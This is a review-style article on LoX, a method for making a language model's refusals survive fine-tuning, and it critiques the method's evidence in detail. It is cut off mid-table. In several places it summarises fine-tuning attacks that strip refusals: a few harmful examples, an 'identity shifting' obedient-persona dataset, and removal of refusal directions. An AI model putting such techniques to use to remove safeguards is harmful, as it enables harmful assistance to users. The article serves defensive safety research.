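# LoX: Low-Rank Extrapolation to Keep a Language Model's Refusals Through Fine-Tuning

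## Why fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals

Low-Rank Extrapolation (LoX) is a method for making a language model's refusals of harmful requests survive later training. Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *LoX* to remedy a weakness that researchers have been measuring since 2023. A short round of further training, even on harmless text, can undo much of a developer's extensive work to teach a model to refuse.

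### Base models, aligned models and fine-tuning

A large language model's developer first trains it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. This pretraining produces a base model and supplies most of the model's knowledge, including knowledge of harmful subjects. A base model has little tendency to answer questions, let alone decline them. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) read a small sample of outputs for *TamperBench* and found that base models from Meta's Llama family mostly continued the user's prompt instead of replying to it.

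Next, the developer may give the model safety training on sample refusals, on human judgments about which of two answers is better, or on both. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which LoX used for its own Llama test models, trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt. It shifts the weights so that the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one, while a penalty keeps the model near its starting point. Unlike the older reinforcement learning from human feedback, DPO needs no separate model to score the answers.

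Alignment produces a model that refuses harmful requests and in most other ways resembles an ordinary chat assistant. The aligned model has the same architecture as the base model and differs only in its weight matrices, so anyone who has both can subtract one model's weights from the other's.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, usually to fit it to some task. Each training example holds a system prompt s, a user's message u and a desired answer a. If θ stands for the aligned model's weights, fine-tuning looks for the change Δθ that makes

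−Σ log p(a | s, u; θ + Δθ)

as small as possible, which is to say that it makes the desired answers as probable as it can. Nothing in that expression refers to refusals. If moving a weight improves the answers in the dataset, training moves it, whatever else that weight was doing. Full fine-tuning may change every weight. A cheaper method, LoRA, freezes the original matrices and trains a small low-rank addition to each.

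Some people download a model's open weights and fine-tune them on their own machines. Others upload a dataset to a vendor's fine-tuning service, and the vendor trains a private copy of the model without releasing the weights.

### Harmless data, fewer refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat with Meta's official recipe and GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service. They used Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with answers. After one pass through the data, they gave each model 330 harmful requests from 11 categories that the companies' usage policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 5, with 5 the worst. The share of answers graded 5 rose in every case.

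Deliberate attacks weakened refusals far more. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, at a cost of under $0.20, raised its harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. Another set of ten examples contained nothing toxic but trained the model to adopt an obedient persona. This "identity shifting" attack, which LoX later reused, raised the rate from 0% to 87.3%, and none of the moderation tools that Qi and colleagues tried flagged the data.

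Those models are now obsolete, but newer models have the same problem. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models of the next generation on only 100 harmless examples, which took 25 weight updates at their settings. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded in their experiments and in those from 2023.

| Model | Harmless data | Before | After | Source |
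|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% | Qi and colleagues |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% | Qi and colleagues |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% | Qi and colleagues |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% | Qi and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Alpaca, 100 examples | 6.2% | 75.4% | Guo and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Dolly, 100 examples | 6.2% | 66.9% | Guo and colleagues |
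| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Alpaca, 100 examples | 7.3% | 63.6% | Guo and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Dolly, 100 examples | 7.3% | 73.6% | Guo and colleagues |

The 2026 runs used a higher learning rate, smaller batches and five passes through the data, so they don't show that newer models are more fragile. The 2023 experiments had already shown that higher learning rates and smaller batches tend to do more damage. The Llama model also dropped from 68.6% to 55.0% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, a loss that few people adapting a model for real use would accept. With LoRA instead of full fine-tuning, the same 100 Alpaca examples left the Llama model at 2.4%, though 5,000 examples brought it to 44.8%.

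Fine-tuning also weakens the refusals of a model that starts with a perfect safety score. Guo and colleagues gave the Llama model extra safety training, using either 256 or about 10,000 examples, until it failed on none of the test requests. After fine-tuning on the 100 Alpaca examples, the version trained on 256 safety examples failed on 85.7% of the requests, and the version trained on about 10,000 failed on 59.6%. This matters for LoX because its test models also start with failure rates at or very near zero.

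Later models show the same weakness. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly examples, and its safety score, assigned by a separate reward model, fell from about 5 to below 1. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models and found that harmless fine-tuning still made them more willing to help with harmful requests. For each pairing of model and method, they searched 40 training configurations and kept the one that produced the most harmful model while preserving its abilities, so their results are closer to what an unlucky user would get than a typical one.

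Fine-tuning seems to weaken safety less in typical use than in laboratory tests. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, audited models that people had already fine-tuned and published. Eight relatives of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored on average 4.9 points lower on safety than the original, on a 100-point scale, but one of the eight is the base model, which never had the original's safety training. Without it the average loss is about 3 points, and one model scored 6 points higher than the original. A smaller group built on Qwen3-1.7B showed no average loss. These samples are tiny and include some deliberately unsafe models, but they suggest that the collapses seen in laboratory tests, though possible, are not typical of fine-tuning.

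### Where the refusals go

Qi and colleagues suggested two possible causes. The model may forget its safety training as it learns new material, or helpfulness and harmlessness may conflict, so that training for one weakens the other. Later work has offered more specific explanations but has not settled the question.

Some evidence indicates that a fine-tuned model can still tell a harmful request from a harmless one. Guo and colleagues took a fine-tuned model that had stopped refusing and replaced its last-layer internal state at the first position of the answer with the aligned model's state on the same request. This restored 96.9% of the lost preference for refusing over complying. Ten safety examples were also enough to bring the rate of harmful answers back to zero after a 100-example fine-tune, which would be surprising if the model had lost the underlying knowledge. Guo and colleagues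 conclude that fine-tuning disturbs the late step that turns recognition of harm into a refusal. *DataShield* (2026) similarly reports that harmless fine-tuning leaves the model's perception of harm intact but makes it more compliant in general.

Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can Native Safety Travel?* that later updates can overwrite safety training that comes after pretraining. This training uses much less data than pretraining and often changes the weights only modestly. In their comparison, a model that saw safety material throughout pretraining kept its refusals much better than one that saw it only afterwards. But the first model also saw far more of that material, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of timing from the effect of amount.

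Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on Dolly moved its weights steadily toward those of a copy trained on harmful data, while movement along a "safety direction" stayed close to zero. This suggests that fine-tuning moved the weights in a new direction rather than simply reversing the model's safety training. However, the researchers derived the safety direction from a round of DPO they ran themselves, which may have changed the weights differently from the original developer's training. The result is relevant to LoX because Perin and colleagues locate the weakness in a few directions of the safety update itself.

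### How the LoX experiments count a failure

The main measure in the LoX experiments is the attack success rate (ASR), and lower is safer. Perin and colleagues take the first 100 requests in AdvBench, a public list of harmful instructions, and record the model's most probable answer to each. GPT-4o mini then reads the request, the answer and Meta's usage policy, and scores the answer from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most unsafe. Only a 5 counts:

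ASR = (number of answers scored 5) / 100

Because the threshold is strict, an answer that gives away part of what the user asked for may score 4 and count the same as a flat refusal. Gibberish also counts the same as a refusal, which is a concern for a method that edits weights directly. With 100 requests, each answer is worth one percentage point, and sampling error alone is about 5 points either way when the true rate is near 50%, so a 3-point gap between two models may be noise, unlike a 30-point gap. The judge adds some noise too, since GPT-4o mini does not always give the same answer the same score. These figures are also not directly comparable with those of Qi and colleagues, who used other requests and another judge, although the scoring rules are based on theirs.

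### One move before release

The LoX threat model, meaning its assumptions about who can do what, treats the developer as the defender. The developer holds both the base and the aligned weights and may alter the model once, after safety training and before anyone else receives it. After release, the fine-tuner controls everything, including the data, the learning rate and the number of passes. The fine-tuner may be malicious or careless. Tamper resistance is the degree to which a model's safeguards survive changes made by others.

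Many defenses require more cooperation than this from the person fine-tuning the model. Qi and colleagues mixed 250 safety examples into the Alpaca data used to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo and cut the rate of harmful answers from 31.8% to 21.8%; using 1,000 examples did no better. The ten-example repair described above works well, and Han and Takahashi built a small add-on that strengthens refusals after fine-tuning, but someone has to apply them. A person who wants the refusals gone won't use any of these defenses, and a person who weakened the refusals by accident may not know the model needs repair.

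Hossain and colleagues make the same distinction. Defenses that act during or after fine-tuning require central control over the process, which a company running a fine-tuning service has but a publisher of open weights does not. Perin and colleagues set aside two earlier methods, RIFT and RoAST, for this reason, since both change the fine-tuning procedure. The publisher therefore has to build the protection into the weights before release, which is hard because it must make a single change without knowing which data or settings that change will have to withstand.

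LoX is one such change. It takes the difference between the aligned and base weights and enlarges the few strongest directions, with no further training. Gabriel Perin and Nina Hirata of the University of São Paulo developed it with Runjin Chen, Xuxi Chen, Zhangyang Wang and Junyuan Hong of the University of Texas at Austin, where Perin was an intern. They posted the paper in June 2025, presented it that year at the Conference on Language Modeling (COLM), and released their code under an open license. Perin and colleagues report that LoX lowers ASR after fine-tuning by 11 to 54 percentage points.

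## How LoX finds and enlarges the main directions of safety training

LoX starts from two copies of a model, the base model and the aligned model, and makes a third. For every weight matrix, the developer first subtracts the base weights from the aligned weights:

ΔW_align = W_align − W_base

This alignment update contains everything safety training changed in that matrix. Perin and colleagues suspected that refusals depend on only a small part of it. Two results from 2024 supported this. Boyi Wei and colleagues had broken models' safety by removing low-rank pieces of their weights, and Andy Arditi and colleagues had suppressed refusals by removing a single direction from models' internal states.

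### Splitting the update into directions

Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes the update as a sum of simple pieces:

ΔW_align = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + s_r u_r v_rᵀ

Each piece measures how far the layer's input points along one direction, v, multiplies the result by a number, s, and adds that much of another direction, u, to the output. The u's are all perpendicular to one another, and so are the v's. The pieces are ordered from the largest s to the smallest, and the sum of the first k is the closest approximation to the update that k such pieces can give.

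Perin and colleagues call the space spanned by the first k output directions the safety subspace. To find the part of any matrix M that lies in it, they put those directions side by side as the columns of a matrix U_k and compute

Proj_k(M) = U_k U_kᵀ M

Applied to the alignment update itself, this projection returns the first k pieces and drops the rest. LoX then adds an extra helping of them to the aligned model:

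W_LoX = W_base + ΔW_align + α · Proj_k(ΔW_align)

The extrapolation factor α sets how much LoX enlarges the chosen directions. The formula multiplies the k largest values of s by 1 + α and leaves the others unchanged, so at α = 1.25 the chosen directions become 2.25 times as strong. Suppose an update is the diagonal matrix diag(3, 1), which has two directions, of sizes 3 and 1. With k = 1 and α = 1.25, LoX adds 3.75 to the larger entry and turns the update into diag(6.75, 1). The finished model has the same architecture as before and takes the same amount of compute to run.

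### Choosing k and α

To choose k, Perin and colleagues add only the top r directions of each update to the base model and look for the smallest r that brings back the aligned model's refusals. They call this number the effective rank. Formally, it is the smallest r for which

ASR(θ_r) − ASR(θ_align) < 0.01

where θ_r stands for the base model plus the top r directions. Since each test request counts for 0.01, the truncated model passes only if it fails on no more requests than the aligned model does.

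The main test model, a Llama-2-7B that Perin and colleagues aligned with 65,600 examples, has an effective rank of 6. A Llama-2-7B aligned with 22,500 examples and two versions of Mistral-7B-v0.3 each have an effective rank of 3. These numbers are approximate. The search covered only 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8 directions, so 5 might also have worked for the main model, and the GPT judge's inconsistency can change the results. The rank counts directions in each matrix separately. Llama-2-7B has seven large matrices in each of its 32 layers, so a rank of 6 amounts to more than 1,300 directions across the model, out of 4,096 available in each matrix.

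LoX has no comparable rule for α. Perin and colleagues used 1.25 for three of the models and 0.5 for the Mistral model aligned with 65,600 examples, because that model produced nonsense at higher values. A developer applying LoX to a new model would have to find a workable α by trial and error.

### The debt to ExPO

The idea of pushing a model's weights further along the path of its training comes from Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*. They had noticed that averaging a model's weights from before and after preference training usually gives a model of in-between quality. So perhaps the trained model is itself an in-between point, on the way from its starting weights to a better model that nobody has trained. Their method, ExPO, estimates that better model by continuing in a straight line:

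θ₂ = θ₁ + α(θ₁ − θ₀)

Here θ₀ is the model before preference training and θ₁ the model after it. Let Ω(θ) measure how well a model matches human preferences, and write Δθ for θ₁ − θ₀. For a small step,

Ω(θ₁ + αΔθ) ≈ Ω(θ₁) + α∇Ω(θ₁)·Δθ

The step helps if Ω was still rising in the direction of training when training ended. Zheng and colleagues think this is common, partly because the penalty in preference training keeps the model from moving further that way.

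If LoX enlarged every direction instead of the top few, its formula would be the same as ExPO's. But ExPO was meant to improve answers, and did so on chat benchmarks, while LoX is meant to make refusals last. The argument for small steps also supports LoX less than it supports ExPO, since Zheng and colleagues only searched values of α from 0.1 to 0.5. Perin and colleagues found that enlarging the whole update broke the model's output sooner than enlarging a few directions did, and they suspect that noise in the weakest directions is the cause.

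Zheng and colleagues warn that extrapolation amplifies whatever the training taught, including unwanted habits such as a preference for long answers. This must also be true of LoX. Its test models were trained on HH-RLHF, a collection of human judgments about helpfulness as well as harmlessness, so the strongest directions of the update may not concern safety alone. In a commercial chat model, the difference from the base model would usually also include the effects of general instruction training.

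### Measuring the effect of fine-tuning

Perin and colleagues wanted to know what becomes of the top directions when someone fine-tunes the model. They defined two ratios:

R_align = ‖Proj_k(ΔW_align)‖ / ‖ΔW_align‖

R_ft = ‖Proj_k(ΔW_align + ΔW_ft)‖ / ‖ΔW_align + ΔW_ft‖

ΔW_ft is the change that fine-tuning makes, and ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. R_align is the share of the alignment update that lies in its top k directions. R_ft is the share of the total change from the base model that lies in those same directions after fine-tuning. If R_ft/R_align is below 1, these directions make up a smaller share of the total change after fine-tuning than before.

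They aligned four copies of Llama-2-7B with different amounts of HH-RLHF data and fine-tuned each on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The table gives the averages over all weight matrices at k = 10 and the ratio calculated from them.

| Alignment examples | R_align | R_ft | R_ft / R_align | ASR after GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22,500 | 0.431 | 0.170 | 0.39 | 53% |
| 32,800 | 0.406 | 0.182 | 0.45 | 32% |
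| 45,000 | 0.471 | 0.219 | 0.46 | 36% |
| 65,600 | 0.387 | 0.218 | 0.56 | 15% |

All four models had an ASR of 0% or 1% before fine-tuning. The models that kept more of their top-direction share generally kept more of their refusals, although ASR rose slightly between the second and third rows. At larger k the ratio varies less from model to model, which Perin and colleagues take as a sign that the top few directions matter most.

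The comparison covers only four models, and the reported figures are inconsistent. For the model with 22,500 examples, Perin and colleagues give the ASR after fine-tuning on GSM8K as 53%, 47% and 33% in different places. The last two rows also fit their account poorly. R_ft is nearly the same in both, yet ASR differs by 21 points, and the ratio improves only because R_align is lower.

### Counteraction or dilution

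Perin and colleagues hypothesize that fine-tuning harms safety by counteracting the top directions. A fall in R_ft does not establish this, because R_ft can also fall when fine-tuning only adds to the rest of the matrix. For example, if fine-tuning adds diag(0, 3) to the earlier update diag(3, 1), the sum is diag(3, 4). The original top direction is unchanged, but its share drops from 0.95 to 0.60.

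Dilution of this kind would account for most of the published numbers. If fine-tuning adds a change in a random direction, F times as large as the alignment update, then in a matrix with d directions one should see roughly

R_ft² = (R_align² + F²k/d) / (1 + F²)

For the model with 65,600 examples, setting F to 1.5 reproduces the reported R_ft at k = 10. With the same F and d = 4,096, the formula gives 0.36 at k = 100, 0.53 at k = 500 and 0.79 at k = 2,000, compared with reported values of 0.369, 0.531 and 0.757. Given this rough fit, the hypothesis isn't needed to explain the data. The fit doesn't refute it, though, because averages over many matrices could hide an attack on the top directions in a few of them.

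Other work gives dilution some support. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of a fine-tuning update falls within the top directions of the alignment update. The amount grew in proportion to the number of directions, as it did for random directions, whether the fine-tuning data were useful or harmful. The finding by Wang and colleagues that fine-tuning moved Qwen3-8B very little along its "safety direction" is also consistent with dilution.

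### Why LoX raises R_ft

Now let fine-tuning add diag(−2, 2), a change that does oppose the top direction:

| | Update before fine-tuning | Update after fine-tuning | R_ft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without LoX | diag(3, 1) | diag(1, 3) | 1/√10 ≈ 0.32 |
| With LoX | diag(6.75, 1) | diag(4.75, 3) | 4.75/√31.56 ≈ 0.85 |

Fine-tuning reduces the strength of the top direction by 2 in both cases. R_ft ends up higher with LoX because that direction was stronger before fine-tuning. The top direction is still stronger after fine-tuning than it was in the original aligned model, which is how LoX should work if the hypothesis is right.

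But the definition of R_ft nearly guarantees that it will rise, whether or not the hypothesis is right. If fine-tuning makes the same change to both models, LoX raises R_ft unless that change subtracts more than 1 + α/2 times the original top component, or 1.625 times at α = 1.25.

Perin and colleagues report that R_ft rose and ASR fell in all five of their main fine-tuning tests, and they infer that stronger top directions lead to more robust safety. Comparing runs with and without LoX shows that LoX lowered ASR in those tests. The rise in R_ft adds little evidence beyond that, and similar rises came with very different gains in safety.

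A better test would interfere with the supposed cause. *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) describes such a test, using a direction in a model's internal activations that points back toward an earlier stage of its training. Blocking movement along that direction during fine-tuning cut harmfulness from 19.0% to 8.5% with little loss in task performance. This suggests that some fine-tuning damage comes from movement in a particular direction, which dilution alone would not explain. However, the paper does not present this direction as the only safety direction, and it is not the subspace that LoX enlarges.

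### Whether the subspace is specific to safety

Ponkshe and colleagues tested whether the top directions hold safety and little else, as the name "safety subspace" implies, on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They took the top directions of each model's alignment update, then fine-tuned the aligned model on either 20,000 math problems or 4,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs. They kept only the part of the fine-tuning change that lay within the top directions and measured its effect. For comparison, they repeated this with directions picked at random from the same update.

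The results below are for a quarter of the directions. Accuracy is the share of GSM8K problems that the math-trained model solved. Harmfulness is the average score, from 1 to 5, of the harmfully trained model's answers to AdvBench requests.

| Model | Accuracy, aligned → fine-tuned | Top quarter | Random quarter | Harmfulness, aligned → fine-tuned | Top quarter | Random quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
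| Llama-3.2 1B | 13% → 36% | 21% | 16% | 2.80 → 4.07 | 3.29 | 3.11 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 47% → 61% | 53% | 50% | 1.55 → 2.09 | 1.80 | 1.66 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 61% → 72% | 64% | 63% | 1.47 → 2.16 | 1.71 | 1.55 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 74% → 81% | 74% | 75% | 1.30 → 2.12 | 1.56 | 1.44 |
| Llama-2 7B | 20% → 30% | 24% | 23% | 1.74 → 3.41 | 2.34 | 1.91 |

The top directions usually passed on more of both the math skill and the harm than random directions did. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any change in these directions has a large effect on behavior, good or bad.

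The symmetry is weaker in the larger models. In Llama-2 7B, the top quarter carried 36% of the increase in harmfulness, compared with 10% for a random quarter. For the gain in accuracy, the shares were closer, at 40% and 30%. In Qwen-2.5 7B, the top quarter had no advantage over a random quarter in accuracy. The differences in accuracy are small enough to be noise, but the results for these two models are consistent with the top directions mattering somewhat more for safety than for math.

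In a second experiment, closer to a realistic accident, Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned on a mixture of 20% harmful examples and 80% math problems, then removed the part of the change that lay within the top directions. Harmfulness and accuracy fell together, and accuracy fell more than when they removed random directions. If the harm had been concentrated in the top directions, harmfulness should have dropped faster than accuracy.

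They also compared the main directions of different updates and found the strongest overlap between harmful training and math training. If alignment and harmful training acted on safety in opposite ways through a shared subspace, those two updates should have overlapped most. The pattern held when they replaced the developer's alignment with their own DPO safety training on the smallest Llama model, which is relevant to LoX because its test models also used DPO.

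Whether safety training changes a model separately from its existing main directions may depend on the training method. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) reports that safety training with LoRA produced an update nearly perpendicular to those directions, with a similarity typically below 0.1, while full fine-tuning generally gave more than 0.4. Zhang et al. (2026), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, report a subspace-based defense that lowered harmfulness without reducing accuracy on GSM8K, so entanglement does not defeat every such defense, although Ponkshe and colleagues suggest it might.

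### What a few directions can do

Ponkshe and colleagues did not test LoX, and their smallest subspace held 1% of the directions, or about 40 in a matrix with 4,096, compared with three to six for LoX. Their experiments undermine the claim that the top directions of the alignment update are specific to safety. The effective-rank test instead measures whether those directions are enough to restore refusals, and they can be enough even if they also affect other behavior. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that particular directions can strongly control refusal within a given model.

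Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, also found that part of an aligned model's weights can restore many refusals. They copied only the feed-forward matrices, which process each token separately, from an aligned model into its base model. On three sets of 30 harmful requests that the base model had answered and the aligned model had refused, one such hybrid refused 19, 17 and 27. Copying only the attention matrices, which pass information between tokens, led to 5, 2 and 10 refusals. The feed-forward hybrid also refused 11 of 30 harmless requests. The effective-rank test would not detect this side effect because it uses only harmful requests. These results suggest that some matrices matter much more than others, whereas LoX enlarges the same number of directions in every matrix.

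An update can be concentrated in a few directions without coming from safety training. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) applied the same decomposition to models trained to reason, kept only the largest piece of each update, and scaled it up to the size of the whole update. According to *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026), the resulting model reasoned practically as well as the fully trained one. Such concentration may be common in updates from this kind of training.

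A direction's size is also an imperfect guide to its importance. In *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, Nakamura (2026) studied the difference between aligned and base models' internal activations. Removing the top three directions of that difference took Gemma-2-9B's refusal rate from 99% to zero, while removing three random ones had no effect. But in Llama-3.1-8B, removing the second-largest direction alone left refusals intact. LoX chooses directions by size and enlarges them all by the same factor, so some of what it amplifies may have little to do with refusing. Enlarging the top directions could still help, but Perin and colleagues don't report enlarging random directions by the same amount, which would show how much the choice of directions matters.

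## What the fine-tuning tests found

For their main experiment, Perin and colleagues applied LoX, with k = 6 and α = 1.25, to a copy of the Llama-2-7B they had aligned with 65,600 examples. They then fine-tuned the original and the copy in the same way on five datasets. Three are harmless: the math problems of GSM8K, and the everyday instructions of Dolly and Alpaca, with any examples about safety removed. The other two are attacks from Qi and colleagues. Identity Shifting consists of the ten examples that teach an obedient persona, and Pure Bad consists of 100 openly harmful examples.

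Perin and colleagues compared LoX with SafeInst, a defense that mixes sample refusals into the fine-tuning data. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) had found that a few hundred such examples, about 3% of the data, made a Llama model much safer. Perin and colleagues added 2.5% sample refusals to the harmless datasets, three examples to Pure Bad and one to Identity Shifting. The table shows the ASR after fine-tuning.

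| Fine-tuning data | No defense | LoX | SafeInst |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Dolly | 52% | 7% | 0% |
| Alpaca | 32% | 9% | 4% |
| Identity Shifting (mean of three runs) | 84.3% | 42.3% | 14% |
| Pure Bad | 63% | 9% | 57% |

Most of these reductions are far too large to be sampling error on 100 requests. SafeInst did as well as LoX on GSM8K and better on Dolly, Alpaca and Identity Shifting. LoX did clearly better on Pure Bad, but SafeInst used only three refusals among 100 harmful examples there, which is very few. When Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples, adding 10 safety examples lowered the rate of harmful answers from 91.8% to 72.1%, and adding 50 lowered it to 26.4%. The stronger argument for LoX is that it doesn't require the person doing the fine-tuning to cooperate.

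LoX did little harm to what the models learned from fine-tuning. GSM8K accuracy was 37.07% without a defense, 36.47% with LoX and 36.31% with SafeInst. The drop with LoX amounts to eight of the 1,319 test problems. After fine-tuning on Dolly, helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 5 was 2.07 without a defense, 2.23 with LoX and 1.94 with SafeInst. Perin and colleagues do not report answer quality after the other three datasets, so some of the low ASRs there could come from broken answers.

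The test is narrow. The researchers used one judge and the same 100 requests to find the effective rank, compare settings and score the finished models. A single rate over all 100 requests also doesn't show differences between kinds of harm. Qi and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning consistently weakened refusals more in some categories, including malware and fraud, than in others.

Pure Bad shows the largest gain, but Perin and colleagues report repeated runs only for Identity Shifting. Their code's README lists scripts only for the other four datasets, which makes the Pure Bad result harder to check.

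### Other models

The gains of 11 to 54 points all come from that one model. Perin and colleagues also tried LoX on three other models, using three of the datasets. Each cell gives the ASR after fine-tuning, first without LoX and then with it.

| Model and alignment examples | GSM8K | Alpaca | Identity Shifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, 22,500 | 47% → 13% | 69% → 56% | 69.3% → 81.3% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3, 22,500 | 12% → 10% | 80% → 77% | 48.3% → 16% |
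| Mistral-7B-v0.3, 65,600 | 22% → 10% | 69% → 66% | 36.6% → 3.3% |

On Alpaca, LoX had almost no effect on the Mistral models. The 3-point difference is within the noise, and both models still complied with about two-thirds or more of the harmful requests. This is a serious weakness because Alpaca represents ordinary users who mean no harm.

Identity Shifting gave LoX its best results on Mistral and its worst on the smaller Llama alignment, where ASR rose by 12 points. The separate runs vary so much that the means need care:

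| Model and alignment examples | Runs without LoX | Runs with LoX |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, 22,500 | 65, 65, 78 | 85, 72, 87 |
| Llama-2-7B, 65,600 | 85, 78, 90 | 12, 38, 77 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3, 22,500 | 60, 33, 52 | 38, 10, 0 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3, 65,600 | 68, 0, 42 | 0, 3, 7 |

In the main experiment, the mean of 42.3% includes one run in which LoX nearly stopped the attack and another in which it made almost no difference. An attacker can repeat a failed run, so the worst result is a better measure of protection against deliberate attacks than the mean. However, one undefended Mistral run ended at 0%, so the attack sometimes fails even without LoX.

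Perin and colleagues conclude that LoX works better on models aligned with more data. The Llama results on Alpaca and Identity Shifting support this, as do the Mistral results on GSM8K. But the two Mistral models gained equally on Alpaca (3 points each) and almost equally on Identity Shifting. The amount of data also wasn't the only setting that changed, since k differed between the two Llama models and α between the two Mistral models.

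Perin and colleagues report inconsistent figures for the same undefended models. The smaller Llama alignment has three different figures after GSM8K, ranging from 33% to 53%, and the main model has two, 11% and 15%. They don't explain the differences, which could come from separate training runs or from the judge. With LoX, the figure for the smaller alignment is 13%, so the gain could be anywhere from 20 to 40 points. LoX helps whichever figure is used, but the 20-point spread is larger than several of the effects in the tables above.

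All four models were also research models that Perin and colleagues had aligned. In tests by Qi and colleagues, Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat kept its refusals better after fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly than the main test model did without a defense in the LoX tests. The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, but a company's chat model may start with refusals that are harder to remove, leaving less room for LoX to help.

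### Stronger fine-tuning

To test whether harder training would weaken the protection, Perin and colleagues fine-tuned the main model on Dolly and GSM8K for six passes, at two learning rates each. LoX gave a lower ASR than the undefended model at every checkpoint except in the GSM8K runs at the higher learning rate, which was double the one in the main experiment. In those runs, LoX matched the undefended model after the first and sixth passes and did worse after the second.

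A person adapting a model would normally keep the checkpoint that does the task best, so the fairest comparison is between those:

| Dataset and model | Task score | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, no defense | 34% accuracy | 16% |
| GSM8K, LoX | 33% accuracy | 5% |
| Dolly, no defense | 3.03 helpfulness | 60% |
| Dolly, LoX | 2.89 helpfulness | 33% |

LoX's results on Dolly are weaker than in the main experiment. The 7% ASR came from a lightly trained model with a helpfulness of 2.23. Training that raised helpfulness to 2.89 also raised ASR to 33%, which is still well below the undefended model's rate but no longer close to safe. Both sets of tests use fixed settings, but Hossain and colleagues argue that defenses need to be tested against a wide range of attacks. Papers in this field choose different attacks, threat models and metrics, they argue, which makes results hard to compare.

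### Varying k and α

Perin and colleagues repeated the GSM8K, Alpaca and Identity Shifting tests on the main model with different numbers of directions (k) and different values of α. On GSM8K, both k = 6 and k = 100 could bring ASR to 0%. On Alpaca, k = 6 gave the lowest ASR at every α. The Identity Shifting results were much less orderly. The table shows their mean ASR over three runs, compared with 84.3% without LoX.

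| Directions enlarged | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 | α = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 97.6% | 93.6% | 46.7% | 42.3% |
| 100 | 77% | 54.6% | 7.3% | 37.6% |
| 500 | 69.3% | 49.6% | 58% | 68.3% |
| All | 51% | 85.7% | 84.7% | not tested |

The best setting, k = 100 with α = 1, is far better than the one the effective-rank rule led to. It is also steadier, with runs of 12%, 5% and 5%. The rule may fall short because its test uses models that haven't been fine-tuned, and making refusals last may take more directions than restoring them. *CSULoRA* (2026), which corrects fine-tuning updates and also relies on the difference between aligned and base weights, similarly cautions that the subspace is a proxy that may be noisy or incomplete.

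Applying LoX weakly made the results worse. With k = 6 and α = 0.5, all three runs ended at 97% or 98%, above every run without LoX. A developer who chose a small α out of caution would have released a model more vulnerable to this attack than the original. Perin and colleagues do not explain this result.

At α = 0.5, enlarging all directions, as ExPO does, worked better on Identity Shifting than any of the low-rank versions, though it lost its advantage as α rose. The same α means different things at different ranks, however, because enlarging more directions changes the weights more. The size of the change LoX adds, relative to the alignment update, is

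‖α · Proj_k(ΔW_align)‖ / ‖ΔW_align‖ = α · R_align

For this model, the average R_align is 0.387 at k = 10, 0.61 at k = 100 and 1 for all directions. Three of the settings therefore add a change about half the size of the update: k = 6 with α = 1.25 (a little under 0.48), k = 100 with α = 0.75 (0.46) and all directions with α = 0.5. Their ASRs of 42.3%, 54.6% and 51% are hard to tell apart given the spread between runs. When the added change was about three-quarters the size of the update, the choice of directions made a large difference, with an ASR of 37.6% for k = 100 and 85.7% for all directions. The sizes are rough because they use averages over many matrices, but they suggest that part of the apparent effect of rank is due to the size of the added change.

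The same conversion complicates the finding that full-rank extrapolation breaks the model sooner. Perin and colleagues considered the outputs broken at α = 1.25 with all directions and at α = 1.5 with k = 6, so the low-rank version breaks at a higher α. But it breaks at a smaller change, less than 0.6 times the size of the alignment update, while full-rank extrapolation was still usable with a change as large as the update.

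### The cost before fine-tuning

A user who runs the released model as it is gets no benefit from LoX and pays for it in quality. Perin and colleagues had a judge model score the answers of the main model from 1 to 5 before any fine-tuning:

| Version | Helpfulness | Clarity | Factuality | Depth | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned model | 2.08 | 2.16 | 2.50 | 1.77 | 1.81 |
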